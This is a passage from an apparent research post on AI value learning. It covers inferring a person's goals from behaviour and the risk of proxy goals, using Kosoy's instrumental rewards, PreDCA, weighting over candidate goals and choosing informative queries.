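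An agent may also combine two ways of deciding. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models agents with a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Methods that assume a rational actor could infer the wrong goals for these agents and recommend interventions that left them worse off. A method adapted to the two systems inferred the goals correctly, but it required knowing that the agent had two systems. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that inferring a reward from a policy requires a behavioral model, which specifies how the policy depends on the reward.

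### Restricting goals to states of the world

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy's post on instrumental reward functions, makes reward depend on the state of the world. It treats two histories as leading to the same state if they support the same predictions about what would follow from any later actions.

Restricting rewards to such states does little to rule out proxies. Vegetables and health are both facts about the world, as are the coin and the end of the level, so "eat vegetables" and "go to the end" are still allowed, with descriptions of the same length.

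The restriction also excludes some things people want. Suppose someone promised a friend, now dead, to burn a letter unread. Reading it first may change nothing that happens later, so both histories can lead to the same state, and no instrumental reward can be higher for one than for the other. Kosoy also mentions that the framework offers no simple, natural way to write down a particular reward.

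### Reading the agent's program

PreDCA treats the user as a program, and Kosoy argues that this gives the machine access to the user's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never came up. The machine could work out what Alice would order if the menu included healthy ice cream, without waiting for the menu to change. Kosoy proposes that the machine consider only the user as they were before it could influence them, so that it gains nothing by altering what they want.

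The program could also help with the climber. The climber never gets caught in a storm, but the program still gives an output for that situation, and running it would show whether the climber would accept an injury to avoid a risk of death. An ordinary expected-utility comparison leaves out this output because the policy never reaches the storm. The machine would therefore need a scoring rule that counts situations the policy avoids, and Kosoy doesn't yet know how to extend that repair to imperfect agents.

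This remains hypothetical for humans, because nobody can read a person's program. A person may also panic in an extreme situation, and panic is a poor guide to what they would want a machine to do there. To discount the panic, the machine would need a way to tell considered choices from bad ones, which the program's output doesn't provide.

### Keeping several goals in play

A machine could give each goal a weight, as PreDCA does, and choose the action with the highest weighted average value, instead of acting on the top-scoring goal. This often makes little difference because the weights are so uneven. After 1,000 of the parent's choices, "buy vegetables" leads by 60 bits, so it has about a billion billion times the weight of "keep the family healthy". The two weights are within a factor of about a thousand only between 1,250 and 1,350 choices. Outside that range, averaging is nearly the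 same as acting on the top-scoring goal. If two goals always predict the same behavior from the parent, more observations don't change their relative weights.

Averaging doesn't guarantee caution even when the weights are close. In the storm, if the longer goal has weight p and the shorter one 1 − p, the certain injury is worth 0.9p and the risky route 0.8, so the machine chooses the injury only if p is above 8/9. Averaging also requires a common scale for the goals, such as 0 to 1, which behavior doesn't determine.

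A more cautious machine could refuse any action that would be terrible under any goal within, say, 300 bits of the best. That would protect the parent's real goal from the start. But many other goals would also fall within 300 bits, including versions of the real goal with arbitrary extra clauses. Some actions required under one of these goals would be terrible under another, so the machine might be able to do almost nothing.

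The weights are more useful for deciding what to find out next. A machine can look for choices on which the leading goals disagree and offer those to the person. If the parent consistently follows U in such cases, about 260 of them would provide as much evidence as 1,300 ordinary choices. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* calls for something similar in training, where situations that separate a proxy from the true goal may be too rare to have much effect. For the climber, the deciding case is a deadly storm, which nobody would stage, so the machine would have to ask. To treat the answer as evidence of what the climber wants, it would need one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.
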